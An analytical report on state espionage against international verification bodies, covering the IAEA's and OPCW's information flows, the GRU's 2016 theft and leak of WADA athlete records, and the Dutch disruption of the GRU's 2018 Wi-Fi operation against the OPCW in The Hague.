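# Espionage and Cyber Operations Against International Verification Bodies

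## What verification bodies hold and why states spy on them

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep to a rule they have agreed on. Most of what the public knows about spying on such bodies comes from two cases. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught agents of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Iran accuses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna of letting information reach Israel, which Iran believes used it to find and kill Iranian nuclear scientists. The Hague operation is very well documented for an espionage case, while Iran's charge remains unproved. Both cases are relevant to a proposed international inspectorate that would check whether AI developers and states keep to agreed limits on AI. The inspectorate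 would need some of the developers' most confidential data, and holding it could give rival states an easier place to steal it.

### What the two bodies collect

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is best known for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work it calls safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

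Most of the IAEA's safeguards information comes from the states themselves. Two model texts set out what a state must hand over, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprinted both in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under the 1972 model, the state declares each facility's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the important equipment, and the way nuclear material moves through the plant. It then reports changes in its stock of nuclear material batch by batch, within 30 days of the end of each month, with notes on what it plans to do next. The additional protocol of 1997 also requires a map of each site with a description of every building, the locations of certain research that involves no nuclear material, and the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years. By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states.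 Iran signed it in 2003 but has not brought it into force.

Neither model requires the state to provide a staff list. The state gives a business name and address for each facility and explains which part of the organisation answers for the material accounts. On request, it also identifies the person or entity working at certain places outside a declared site. Inspectors can learn other names during their visits, since the state's representatives may accompany them, and an inspector who returns to the same plant year after year will presumably learn who runs it. So when Iran says that names leaked, it matters which names the IAEA held and how it got them.

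Inspectors add their own measurements, camera recordings and samples to the declarations. The IAEA also holds intelligence from other governments. In *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency describes such third-party information as a very small part of what it has, which is probably right for the average state but misleading for the contested ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, described Iran as the most prominent case in which the agency was using a lot of it. It also recalled that Russia protested when the agency's then head suggested, based partly on member states' intelligence, that Iran had worked on weapons. James Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judged that this sharing creates risks for both the intelligence services and the verification bodies, but that arms control cannot be verified well without it. One risk is that anyone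 who gets into the IAEA's file on a suspect state may learn both what that state declared and what other states' spies know about it.

The OPCW has carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and has 193 member states. They declare any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations, and the organisation investigates reports of chemical weapons use. Much of the information it sees therefore belongs to ordinary companies. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) suggests its most sensitive class for site plans and photographs, process diagrams, samples and their results, and lists of a firm's customers with the quantities each one bought. It suggests the next class down for inspection reports, the goals of an inspection at a particular facility, and the inspectors' travel arrangements.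 A foreign intelligence service that knows which hotel an inspector is using can set up an antenna nearby to intercept the inspector's communications.

### How information travels and where it can be lost

IAEA inspectors wipe dust from surfaces inside buildings and use these environmental samples to look for undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*. When a sample is first taken, only the inspector and the state's escorts know where it came from. The inspected state has the advantage at this stage because it controls the building, the roads and the telephone network, and its security service can follow the inspector or try to copy a laptop.

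The smear then goes to the IAEA's own laboratory or, as the IAEA explains, to a certified one in a member state. A spy could therefore also reach the laboratory's analysts and computers. Cameras and sensors left in a plant can send encrypted data directly to the agency.

In Vienna the agency's permanent staff, the secretariat, compare the laboratory result with the state's declarations, satellite images and any intelligence other governments have supplied. If something does not fit, they ask the state about it. The secretariat is the only point on the route that has all this information, so a successful theft there would yield the most. A thief might get in through the network or recruit someone who works there.

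Next the director general reports to the Board of Governors. According to NTI's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), the board designates 13 of its 35 member states, the agency's General Conference elects the other 22, and the board generally meets five times a year. A report to the board contains much less than the file behind it. The IAEA leaves out some of the technical detail and shares part of what it omits in briefings for member states only. It also restricts the reports' circulation, and nobody may publish them unless the board agrees.

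The text then goes to the capitals, where each government handles IAEA papers by its own standards. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* quotes an IAEA proposal conceding that members "no doubt exercise different degrees of restrictiveness."

Leaks at this last stage are routine. In June 2020 Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that Western news agencies were quoting a confidential report on Iran five minutes after board members received it, as TASS reported in *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA*. He was sure that the secretariat was not to blame, and in Iran News' *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous* he blamed "some individual Member States", without naming any. After another leak that December, Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, carried an Iranian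 demand that the agency rethink its use of GovAtom, the online service through which delegations read board documents. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran, and by early afternoon the Associated Press had published a story on it, which Naharnet ran as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Nobody seriously disputes that the reports leak, but there are only accusations about who leaks them.

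Chemical declarations have many more lawful readers than nuclear material accounts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW routinely gives each of its nearly 200 member states the others' initial and annual declarations, so that each can satisfy itself that the rest comply. The IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, apart from what the board needs, so a nuclear material account should never leave the secretariat.

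At both the IAEA and the OPCW, information becomes less detailed as it is shared more widely. A spy who wants the layout of a plant has to get it from the secretariat or at the site, but one who wants only the inspectors' conclusions can wait for a delegation to share them. To prevent theft from headquarters, the IAEA can examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, and the OPCW can keep site plans locked up at the inspected factory.

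Both organisations also have confidentiality rules that bind staff to secrecy and limit who may see what. These rules help prevent careless disclosure but do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service, and neither body has much power over what happens to a document in a member state's foreign ministry.

### Why states do it

An inspected state may want to learn what the inspectors know. If it is hiding something, finding out which sites they suspect and which of its answers they disbelieve lets it prepare a better story or clean a building in time. The IAEA believes Iran has collected this kind of information. In May 2025 it told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

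Another state may spy on a verification body to learn about the inspected state. It may be a neighbour worried about a nuclear programme or a competitor curious about a chemical process. The body's inspectors have already done the hard part by lawfully entering the site and recording what they saw.

Attackers can use the same information to find targets. In *Security of Nuclear Information*, the IAEA warns that adversaries who obtained a facility's protection plan would know the obstacles they would face, and it also treats details about an organisation's personnel as sensitive. Iran claims that breaches at the IAEA have helped saboteurs strike nuclear sites, and its state news agency, IRNA, repeated the claim in September 2026 in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*. Iran also links the IAEA to the deaths of its scientists. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether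 the motive for spying is to find targets or ordinary curiosity about the inspected state until someone acts on the information.

Some spies want to damage the body's reputation more than they want its secrets. They can publish what they stole, release only the embarrassing parts, or show that the organisation cannot keep information confidential. A public accusation does some of this damage without theft. In November 2026 Iran's foreign ministry blamed Western pressure for the repeated early leaks and called them an intentional flaw in the IAEA's management. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the complaint under the headline *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Iran benefits from this charge whenever a report goes against it, so the evidence needs close scrutiny, but the charge may still be true.

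### How they get in

Remote hacking is the cheapest way to spy on a verification body. It often starts with spearphishing, a deceptive message written for a specific person to obtain a password or get them to open malicious software. The attackers stay in their own country and lose little if an attempt fails.

Where that does not work, a service can mount a close-access operation, in which hackers travel to the target and work from nearby, for example through its Wi-Fi. The GRU did this in The Hague, exposing its team to the risk of arrest, which hackers in Moscow rarely face.

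A staff member, contractor or laboratory analyst can copy files or pass on what they know without any break-in. Because the bodies recruit from their member states, a foreign intelligence service may be able to pressure someone through family or career at home. Iran has alleged an insider leak at the IAEA. In early November 2026 the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

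The last route is through member states that receive documents legitimately and then pass them to a newspaper or an ally. It is debatable whether this counts as spying. The inspected state suffers the same loss, and the leak is harder to trace because so many governments held the same text.

### Allegation, attribution and proof

Eslami's statement about Grossi is an allegation, a charge made without showing evidence that others can check. An official attribution carries more weight because a government or the body itself has investigated, named the culprit and staked its credibility on the finding, though it may keep the evidence secret. The IAEA's "conclusive evidence" of 2025 falls into this category. A fact is proved when others can examine the evidence and it is strong enough that a denial makes little difference, as when the police or a security service detain agents with their hacking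 equipment. In a single case, it may be proved who tried to break in, officially attributed why they did it, and only alleged that anyone came to harm.

Proof of spying is rare. Spies deny what they do, and a copied file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The victim also has reason to keep quiet, because a verification body depends on states sharing information, and every breach it admits gives them a reason to share less. Third parties who know what happened often say nothing either. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) argue that states often withhold what they know about others' violations because disclosure would expose their sources and methods. They think international bodies that can keep secrets ease the problem, since states can give them evidence in confidence. In *Secrets in Global Governance*,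 Carnegie and Carson apply the same reasoning to commercially sensitive information. Their argument concerns breaches of international rules in general, but it fits espionage well, since a service that detects a rival inside the IAEA's network probably used a method it wants to use again. It also implies that a body that earns trust by keeping secrets will collect more information worth stealing.

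Even when information has clearly got out, its source can remain uncertain. An attacker who knows a scientist's name may have learned it from an inspector's notes, a published paper, an intercepted call or an agent in the scientist's institute, so proof that the IAEA held the name is not proof that the attacker got it there.

This skews the public record towards operations that went wrong. The public knows a good deal about the operation in The Hague because the GRU sent people there and the Dutch caught them. A quiet insider, or a diplomat who forwards a report to a friendly government, leaves no comparable evidence, so the small number of proven cases is a poor measure of how often states use those routes.

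## The theft of athletes' records from the World Anti-Doping Agency, 2016

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) learned that hackers had accessed its database when the stolen records appeared online. In September 2016 a group calling itself the "Fancy Bears' Hack Team" began publishing Olympic athletes' medical files, and two years later American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers over the theft. The public knows an unusual amount about how the hackers worked because they sought newspaper coverage and because Dutch intelligence later seized equipment from some of them in the Netherlands.

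WADA is less obviously a verification body than the IAEA or the OPCW. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) prompted its creation in 1999, and the sports movement and governments fund it equally. Its rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, binds sports federations, national anti-doping agencies and major event organisers. Under WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025), these signatories must report on their own compliance, and WADA checks them with questionnaires, information requests and audits. The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne decides disputes over its findings. The first version of this standard took effect in April 2018, but by then WADA had already spent years on something close to a compliance check on a government, investigating whether the Russian state was rigging its athletes' drug tests.

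WADA runs its checks partly through a database called ADAMS. It held laboratory results and location details for nearly 30,000 athletes, according to the *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the fullest account of the operation. Testers use the locations to make unannounced visits. ADAMS also holds records of therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take a prohibited substance for a medical condition. Each record lists the athlete's name with a banned drug and a daily dose, so a reader who does not know the rules may well take it for proof of cheating.

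### Russia's quarrel with WADA

In November 2015 a commission appointed by WADA reported widespread doping in Russian athletics. The following May the former head of Russia's anti-doping laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, told American journalists that the state had run a doping scheme at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate and gave him 57 days.

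*The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) concluded that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the cheating with help from the FSB, the domestic security service. Whenever a first screening in the Moscow laboratory was positive, staff passed the athlete's name to the deputy sports minister, who answered "save" or "quarantine". For a "save", they entered the sample in ADAMS as negative and falsified the laboratory's own records to match. That was too risky in Sochi, where independent observers were present, so staff passed sample bottles through a hole in the wall. An FSB officer took away the sealed bottles and brought them back open so that clean urine could replace the original. If McLaren was right, Russian officials had been entering false results in ADAMS for years before the GRU stole data from it.

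On 18 July 2016, McLaren's report came out, WADA's executive committee recommended keeping Russia's team out of the Rio Olympics, and someone began scanning WADA's network for weak points from several internet addresses. The IOC left the decision to the individual sports, which kept out 111 Russian athletes, while the International Paralympic Committee banned Russia's whole team. On 25 July, the day after the IOC's decision, attackers tried to swamp WADA's website with traffic. The timing is consistent with the prosecutors' allegation that the GRU wanted to retaliate against the officials who had exposed Russian doping and to undermine their work.

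### From the first emails to the stolen files

According to the prosecutors, the attempt on ADAMS itself began on 2 August, when Ivan Yermakov, an officer in the GRU's Unit 26165, looked up how its users recover a lost password. Over the next week the hackers registered two domains that closely resembled WADA's own. One replaced the "m" with a "w", and the other replaced it with "rn", which is easy to miss in many typefaces.

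On 4 August, the hackers posed as WADA's chief technology officer and sent eleven employees a message asking them to confirm their email accounts through a link. About four clicked on it, and the hackers got their passwords. The next day, Yermakov studied one employee's LinkedIn profile, and within minutes the hackers had prepared a link for that person, who also clicked on it. On 9 August, they posed as an IT manager and told staff to update network software, and at least one employee typed in a password.

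The spearphishing worked, but it apparently did not give the hackers the access they needed, since an ordinary employee's email password does not necessarily open ADAMS. In *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, a summary of the case, the U.S. Department of Justice said the hackers had probably either missed the passwords they needed or captured accounts without the right access.

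WADA (2016) disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password in early August to open the ADAMS account of Yuliya Stepanova, the runner whose evidence had helped expose Russian doping. WADA did not name a culprit. Because ADAMS stores athletes' whereabouts, this intrusion may have been more dangerous than the later theft of medical files, though there is no sign that anyone used it to find her.

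Two more officers from Unit 26165, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, were in Rio from 13 to 19 August, during the Games, to attack the Wi-Fi used by anti-doping officials. Yermakov helped remotely by researching a hotel chain where many of the officials were staying and ways to break into the routers at some of its hotels. On 19 August, about 15 hours before the two men left, an IOC anti-doping official logged into ADAMS from a Brazilian internet address, and the hackers captured the username and password. They used that login and a second one the official had for the Games to enter the database, and copied large amounts of data on 29 August and 6 September.

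The GRU probably planned from the start to work at the Rio Games, where the officials it cared about would be gathered in a few hotels, and tried the cheaper method of spearphishing at the same time. Most accounts say it sent people to Rio because the emails had not been enough, but the dates in the indictment do not quite fit this. Morenets made a first trip to Rio from 10 to 19 July. It began eight days before McLaren published and more than three weeks before the first spearphishing message to WADA that the prosecutors describe.

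In 2016 WADA blamed spearphishing, both in its first statement and in an incident report of 5 October, which Infobae republished as *Cyber Security Update* (2021). The prosecutors' account differs and is probably better, because they had two more years and some of the officers' own equipment to work with, but it does not explain exactly how the hackers captured the official's password.

In either version, the weak point was an account that WADA did not run. In June 2016 WADA had set up a separate section of ADAMS for the Rio Games and given the IOC full administrative control, so the IOC issued the logins. This left WADA dependent on the security habits of people it did not employ, some of them working from hotels abroad. The separation also limited the loss. The intruders could see the exemption histories of athletes who competed in Rio, but WADA and the American prosecutors agree that they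 did not breach the wider database. By 5 October, the security firm Mandiant had finished more than 90 per cent of its analysis and found no sign of further theft.

Officials' travel also exposed the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which had pressed for a complete ban on Russia, to the hackers. In mid-August they made 24,227 attempts to break into one of its websites by typing database commands into the site's fields, but the prosecutors do not claim that any succeeded. On 6 September they got the login of a senior USADA official who had been working over Wi-Fi in Rio. This gave them access to a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of test results and athletes' prescriptions. They then tried the login on 33 other USADA systems and failed to get into any.

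### The hotel in Lausanne

On 15 September the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (2016), Canada's national anti-doping agency, alerted Canadian sport to the theft at WADA. Four days later the GRU had access to the laptop of one of the centre's senior officials.

The official was in Lausanne for an anti-doping conference hosted by WADA. Morenets and Serebriakov arrived on 18 September. Serebriakov took a room in the conference hotel, and Morenets took one in a nearby hotel where other anti-doping officials were staying. On 19 September they broke into the conference hotel's Wi-Fi, used it to access the official's laptop, read emails and tried to install malicious software.

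The next day the official happened to look through the laptop's sent mail and found a message the official had not written, addressed to the chief medical officer of another sports body. It ended with a botched imitation of a phone signature, "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen", and seemed to contain a malicious link. The hackers were evidently trying to use the official's account to reach a colleague who trusted the official.

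From the laptop, they used the official's login to enter the centre's network in Canada. They stayed until at least 24 October, when the centre took its network offline. The official had found the forged email nearly five weeks earlier, and the prosecutors do not explain the delay.

In both Rio and Lausanne, the hackers targeted people from WADA's partner organisations who were travelling and using other people's networks. An official in a hotel has the same access to confidential files as at the office, but much less protection. Conferences make such attacks easier because they bring many officials together in one place on published dates.

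Between December 2016 and January 2017 the hackers took more than 100 documents from the computer of the head of anti-doping at FIFA, football's governing body. Many concerned McLaren's findings and the evidence behind them. In January they also got into the computers of at least four officials at the IAAF, the world athletics federation, three weeks before it was due to make a recommendation on readmitting Russia. The hackers could record the officials' keystrokes and monitor their Skype conversations. The GRU may have wanted to learn what the federation would decide, as well as to find material for its website.

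### Publishing the records

The hackers registered their website on 1 September 2016 and posted the first athletes' files on 12 September. They started with Americans, including the gymnast Simone Biles and the tennis players Serena and Venus Williams. WADA (2016) confirmed a second batch two days later, covering 25 athletes from eight countries. Releases continued until May 2018. By then the site had exposed about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, along with emails from several anti-doping bodies. The website sorted athletes by nationality and sport and attached diagnoses to their names, such as "drug addiction" and "circulatory collapse".

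WADA noticed within weeks that some of the published files did not match the data in ADAMS, and reported this in October. The prosecutors alleged that many of the WADA documents on the site did not accurately reflect the originals. Neither gave an example of a changed record, so it is hard to tell whether the hackers invented drugs and doses or mostly rearranged real data into misleading documents. To prove that a published file was false, WADA would have had to publish the true one, which was also a confidential medical record. It could only ask athletes to get in touch if they spotted mistakes.

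The hackers sought press coverage by sending direct messages on Twitter to about 116 reporters and exchanging emails with about 70. The Justice Department added these figures to get its total of 186. The hackers asked only that the reporters name the group and send back a link to the story. Some reporters asked for exclusive material, which the hackers promised them, and one suggested keywords for searching the stolen files.

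Vladimir Putin made use of the leak within days. On 16 September he said that Russia did not support the hackers but that their material was bound to interest the sporting world, according to DW's *Putin* (2016). He said it seemed that healthy athletes were legally taking drugs forbidden to others, while disabled Russians were barred from the Paralympics on mere suspicion. Three days later he said the hack had shown that the Paralympic ban was "hypocritical" (Associated Press, 2016). The hackers made a similar case in their posts, accusing WADA's leaders of following an "Anglo-Saxon" political agenda.

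The theft looks mainly like an attack on WADA's reputation. The exemptions did not show that McLaren was wrong about Moscow or Sochi, but the hackers only needed to suggest that everyone cheated and that WADA approved of it when Westerners did. The records also could not have told Russia much about what WADA knew of its doping. For that, it needed investigators' files, which it later targeted at FIFA and the IAAF.

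In July 2017, the hackers also published IAAF files that included information about informants and open investigations. IAAF (2017) apologised, and its president, Sebastian Coe, said that such leaks put informants at risk. Informants are hard to replace, so this leak may have hurt anti-doping work more than the release of famous athletes' medical files did.

Canada's privacy commissioner opened a complaint about WADA's own security in December 2016. The resulting report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Breach of the World Anti-Doping database* (2018), found that WADA's safeguards did not match the sensitivity of the data, and WADA signed an agreement with the office to correct this. In 2026 the same office dealt with another complaint about ADAMS, which alleged that international federations with lawful access to the data were using it to assess athletes' eligibility on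 the basis of sex without their knowledge. WADA agreed to remedial measures in that case too.

### The denials and the untried charges

Russia denied involvement from the first day. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that any involvement by the government or its secret services was "simply ruled out", according to TASS's *Kremlin says Russia's role in hacker attack on WADA ruled out*. He also questioned whether WADA had any evidence. That was a fair point at the time, because WADA had cited only unnamed law enforcement authorities for its claim that the attacks came from Russia.

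On 4 October 2018, governments named the GRU as responsible. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada identifies malicious cyber-activity by Russia* (2018) blamed it "with high confidence" for the intrusions at both WADA and the Canadian centre. The United States announced its charges the same day. Russia's embassy in Ottawa dismissed the allegations as "cheap spy fiction and fake news", according to Radio Canada International's *Canada and allies accuse Russia of malicious cyber operations* (2018).

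A grand jury in Pennsylvania had returned the indictment on 3 October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GRU Hacking to Undermine Anti-Doping Efforts*. The indictment charged Yermakov, Morenets, Serebriakov and four others with conspiracy to hack computers, wire fraud and money laundering, and five of the seven also with identity theft. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges. No court has tried these charges, which the Justice Department itself described as "merely accusations". The defendants were living in Russia, so a trial is unlikely.

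The American documents also differ about the Court of Arbitration for Sport. *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania, lists the court among the organisations that lost data. The Justice Department noted in its own summary that the indictment does not allege a breach there.

The evidence is strongest for Lausanne. Equipment that the Dutch seized from the officers in 2018 had connected to the Wi-Fi at both hotels in September 2016, and Britain's ambassador in The Hague said a captured laptop showed the same link. An image on Serebriakov's equipment shows only that he was at the Rio Olympics on 14 August. The public still has only the prosecutors' account of the capture of the IOC official's password, which gave access to ADAMS.

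## The Russian operation against the OPCW in The Hague, 2018

On 13 April 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, caught four Russians in The Hague trying to get into the OPCW's Wi-Fi from the car park of the hotel next door. It seized equipment from their rented Citroën and a backpack, and this equipment tied GRU officers to the hotels in Lausanne. The MIVD put the men on a plane to Moscow that day, and the Dutch government did not disclose the operation publicly for nearly six months.

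### Salisbury and Douma

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and asked the OPCW to identify the poison independently. An OPCW team took its own samples between 21 and 23 March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. It sent them to four designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW regularly tests and uses for analysis.

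On 12 April the OPCW published a summary confirming Britain's identification of the substance, one of the Novichok family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. The summary did not identify the maker of the substance. The OPCW also sent a full, classified report to all its member states, including Russia.

Meanwhile, the OPCW was preparing to send a fact-finding mission to Douma in Syria after a reported chemical attack there on 7 April. The Syrian government was Russia's ally, so two of the OPCW's most urgent tasks could embarrass Moscow. The OPCW (2018) later disclosed that it had noticed more "cyber-related activities" since early 2018 and had told its member states, but did not say who was behind them.

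### From the airport to the car park

The public knows what happened next mainly from two sources. One is a Dutch press conference on 4 October 2018, for which the MIVD prepared a 35-page presentation, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018). The other is the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, which also covers the anti-doping thefts and whose allegations no court has tested.

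On 10 April Aleksei Morenets took a taxi to Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport from a street at the rear entrance of his GRU unit's headquarters, and kept the receipt. He flew to Amsterdam with Evgenii Serebriakov, his partner in Rio and Lausanne, and two other officers, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin. The Dutch described Morenets and Serebriakov as the hackers and the other two as human intelligence support. All four had diplomatic passports, with almost identical serial numbers according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted*. An official from the Russian embassy met them and took them through customs. Some press reports date their arrival to 4 April, and The Register (2018) gives 13 April, but the American and Dutch accounts agree on 10 April.

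The MIVD was already watching the group. According to the journalist Elke Wittich, it had received a tip from British intelligence and had findings of its own. Its presentation included a photograph of the group at the airport.

The men checked into a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. On 11 April Sotnikov and Minin rented the car, and the team hid its equipment in the boot. The next day all four moved to another hotel beside the headquarters. They spent some of their time walking around and photographing the OPCW's building, according to the Atlantic Council's *GRU 26165* (2022), a study of the unit.

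On Friday 13 April they parked with the boot facing the OPCW and laid a jacket over the antenna on the rear shelf. The MIVD intervened at about 4.30 pm. Morenets tried to destroy a phone. By the end of the day the men were on their way to Moscow without their equipment.

The system in the boot could pick up Wi-Fi signals from a distance, identify the network's users and capture their login details. The team could run it from a laptop plugged into it or remotely over a mobile connection. Serebriakov's backpack held smaller tools, including a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device costing about $100 that imitates a legitimate network so that people connect to it by mistake. Companies also use Pineapples to test their own security, which is relevant to the explanation Russia later gave.

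According to American prosecutors, a travelling GRU team that captures a login usually hands its access to colleagues in Russia, who then explore the network remotely. The MIVD's director, Onno Eichelsheim, said the officers had planned to infect the OPCW's network with a technique his service had not seen before, but he did not explain it. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an analysis on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, compared it with a method of the American National Security Agency that diverts a target's wireless traffic to a server, which then installs spyware. The comparison shows what was technically possible, but not what the Russians would have done.

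According to the same analysis, the GRU had likely tried to hack the OPCW remotely before it sent anyone. That fits the prosecutors' description of how the unit usually worked and the increase in cyber activity the OPCW reported. But nobody has published evidence of a particular failed attempt, and the GRU may have planned the visit from the start, as it probably did in Rio.

### What the men left behind

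Besides the taxi receipt, the Dutch found that the four officers had a phone first activated near a GRU building in Moscow, and €20,000 and $20,000 in cash. The men had also taken the rubbish from their hotel room, including empty beer cans, presumably to leave no trace there.

Serebriakov's equipment still held a list of the Wi-Fi networks it had joined, including those of the two hotels in Lausanne and, in December 2017, a hotel in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia was part of the international investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Russian missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, wrote in a letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2018), that one of the four had taken part in a GRU operation against Malaysia's investigation. The American prosecutors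 mention only the hotel's Wi-Fi. There is therefore public evidence that the equipment was in Kuala Lumpur, but only statements by the Dutch and British governments about what its owner did there.

The prosecutors concluded that the team meant to attack the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland next. Spiez was one of the OPCW's designated laboratories and, according to the prosecutors, analysed the Salisbury poison. Serebriakov searched for the laboratory online on 9 April, the day before the flight. The men also had train tickets for 17 April from The Hague to Bern, which is a short train ride from Spiez.

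Frank Groenewegen of the Dutch security company Fox-IT told Wittich that one would expect such spies to get a new, empty laptop for an operation abroad. The Electrospaces analysis instead attributes the carelessness to the GRU's belief that the Netherlands was not a dangerous place to work, so it took none of the precautions it would have taken in a hostile country. The security researchers at Lab52 came to the same conclusion. If they are right, the quality of the evidence reflects the GRU's low estimate of the risk more than its general competence, and it would be unwise to expect as many clues next time.

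Nobody has shown that the GRU entered the OPCW's network in this operation, and Eichelsheim said that it had not breached the organisation's security. Official accounts differ slightly on how far the men got. Bijleveld told parliament that they "were making preparations to hack", while the government's press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW*, described the equipment as operational when the MIVD interrupted them. The prosecutors also allege that the team had switched it on. It may therefore have been collecting signals for a short time, but none of these accounts mentions a captured password. One general paragraph of the indictment lists the OPCW among organisations whose computers the GRU conspired to enter, but the detailed paragraphs on The Hague do not allege a successful break-in.

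The motive is also uncertain. Eichelsheim said nothing on the equipment explained why the GRU had chosen the OPCW. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked why Russia would hack the body investigating the Novichok attack "if you weren't the guilty party". This is a weak argument, because a government that believed itself falsely accused would also want to know what the investigators had. The attempt also came a day after the OPCW finished its Salisbury report and sent Russia a copy.

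Even as a member state, Russia could not get the material behind the report, such as the laboratories' own analyses and names, or the planning for Douma. The searches for Spiez suggest that the laboratory work was at least part of the target. The Atlantic Council's study suggests a more aggressive purpose, to disrupt the investigation, and notes that the GRU may have been trying to contain the damage from its own botched assassination. The same unit did not always keep what it stole secret, as its release of the athletes' records shows. But the MIVD stopped the operation too early for anyone to know whether disruption was the aim.

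### Why the Dutch did not arrest them

The men had diplomatic passports, but the Netherlands had not accredited them as diplomats, according to NL Times' *Intelligence service boss wanted Russian spies out of NL* (2018), so diplomatic immunity did not rule out arresting them. Eichelsheim himself decided against it. He said that the MIVD was running a counter-intelligence operation, that no police investigation was under way, and that he wanted to end the threat to the OPCW as fast as possible.

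The prime minister, Mark Rutte, defended the decision not to arrest the Russian spies. He said the priority had been to stop the operation and learn as much as possible about it (Dawn, *Dutch PM defends decision not to arrest Russian spies*, 2018). In remarks carried by Nordot, he said that taking the men straight to the airport had also let the Dutch seize their belongings. An arrest would presumably have allowed that too, but the equipment would then have become evidence in a criminal case, and the defence could have asked how the MIVD had found the men.

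Bijleveld offered another, less convincing reason. She said that an arrest requires a crime and that the men had not yet committed one, because the Dutch had foiled the operation. Constant Hijzen, a researcher at Leiden University, pointed out that espionage is a criminal offence and that the Dutch had caught the men in the act (Leiden University, 2018). American prosecutors later included the same trip in a conspiracy charge.

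In DutchNews.nl's *Dutch did not arrest alleged spy hackers due to sensitive Russian relations* (2018), the lawyer Geert-Jan Knoops suggested that the government had left the prosecution to the Americans because it did not want to risk its relations with Russia during the MH17 investigation. He had no direct evidence for this. The Dutch publicly embarrassed Russia six months after the operation, while the MH17 investigation was still going on, which makes his theory harder to believe, though the government's priorities may have changed in between.

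Custom probably explains the expulsion as much as any of these reasons. States usually send foreign spies home, partly because they want the same treatment for their own. Expulsion also let the Dutch keep the laptop, which was more useful to them than a conviction.

By acting so early, the MIVD gave up a chance to learn the purpose of the operation. Security services often watch an intruder for a while to see what the intruder wants, but doing so here would have meant letting the GRU into the network of an organisation that the Netherlands had promised to protect.

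### Going public

News of the case began to leak on 13 September 2018, when the Dutch newspaper NRC and the Swiss Tages-Anzeiger reported that European services had caught two Russian spies in The Hague who were on their way to hack Spiez. DutchNews.nl's *Russian spies detained in The Hague were planning cyber break-in* (2018) summarised their story, which gave the wrong number of men but was right about the Spiez plan. Swiss prosecutors confirmed that they had been investigating the two since March, before the trip to The Hague, so their case presumably concerned something older, such as the Lausanne hack.

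On 4 October the Dutch government published the officers' names, passports and photographs. In a letter to parliament, Bijleveld called this an unusual step and said that exposure would make it harder for the officers to work abroad again. The date depended largely on the Americans. The US Justice Department had asked the Dutch for legal assistance on 6 August, Dutch prosecutors had supplied information from the MIVD, and the Dutch held their press conference on the day of the American charges. Britain also published a list of GRU cyberattacks. The allies had begun to name GRU officers publicly that summer, over the hacking of the Democratic Party in the United States and over Salisbury, and the Hague case suited that policy well.

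The Dutch foreign ministry briefed the OPCW's director-general on 4 October, according to the OPCW's statement of that day. The statement does not make clear whether the Dutch had told anyone at the organisation before then. If they had not, the OPCW did not know for almost six months that GRU officers had parked outside its building with an antenna.

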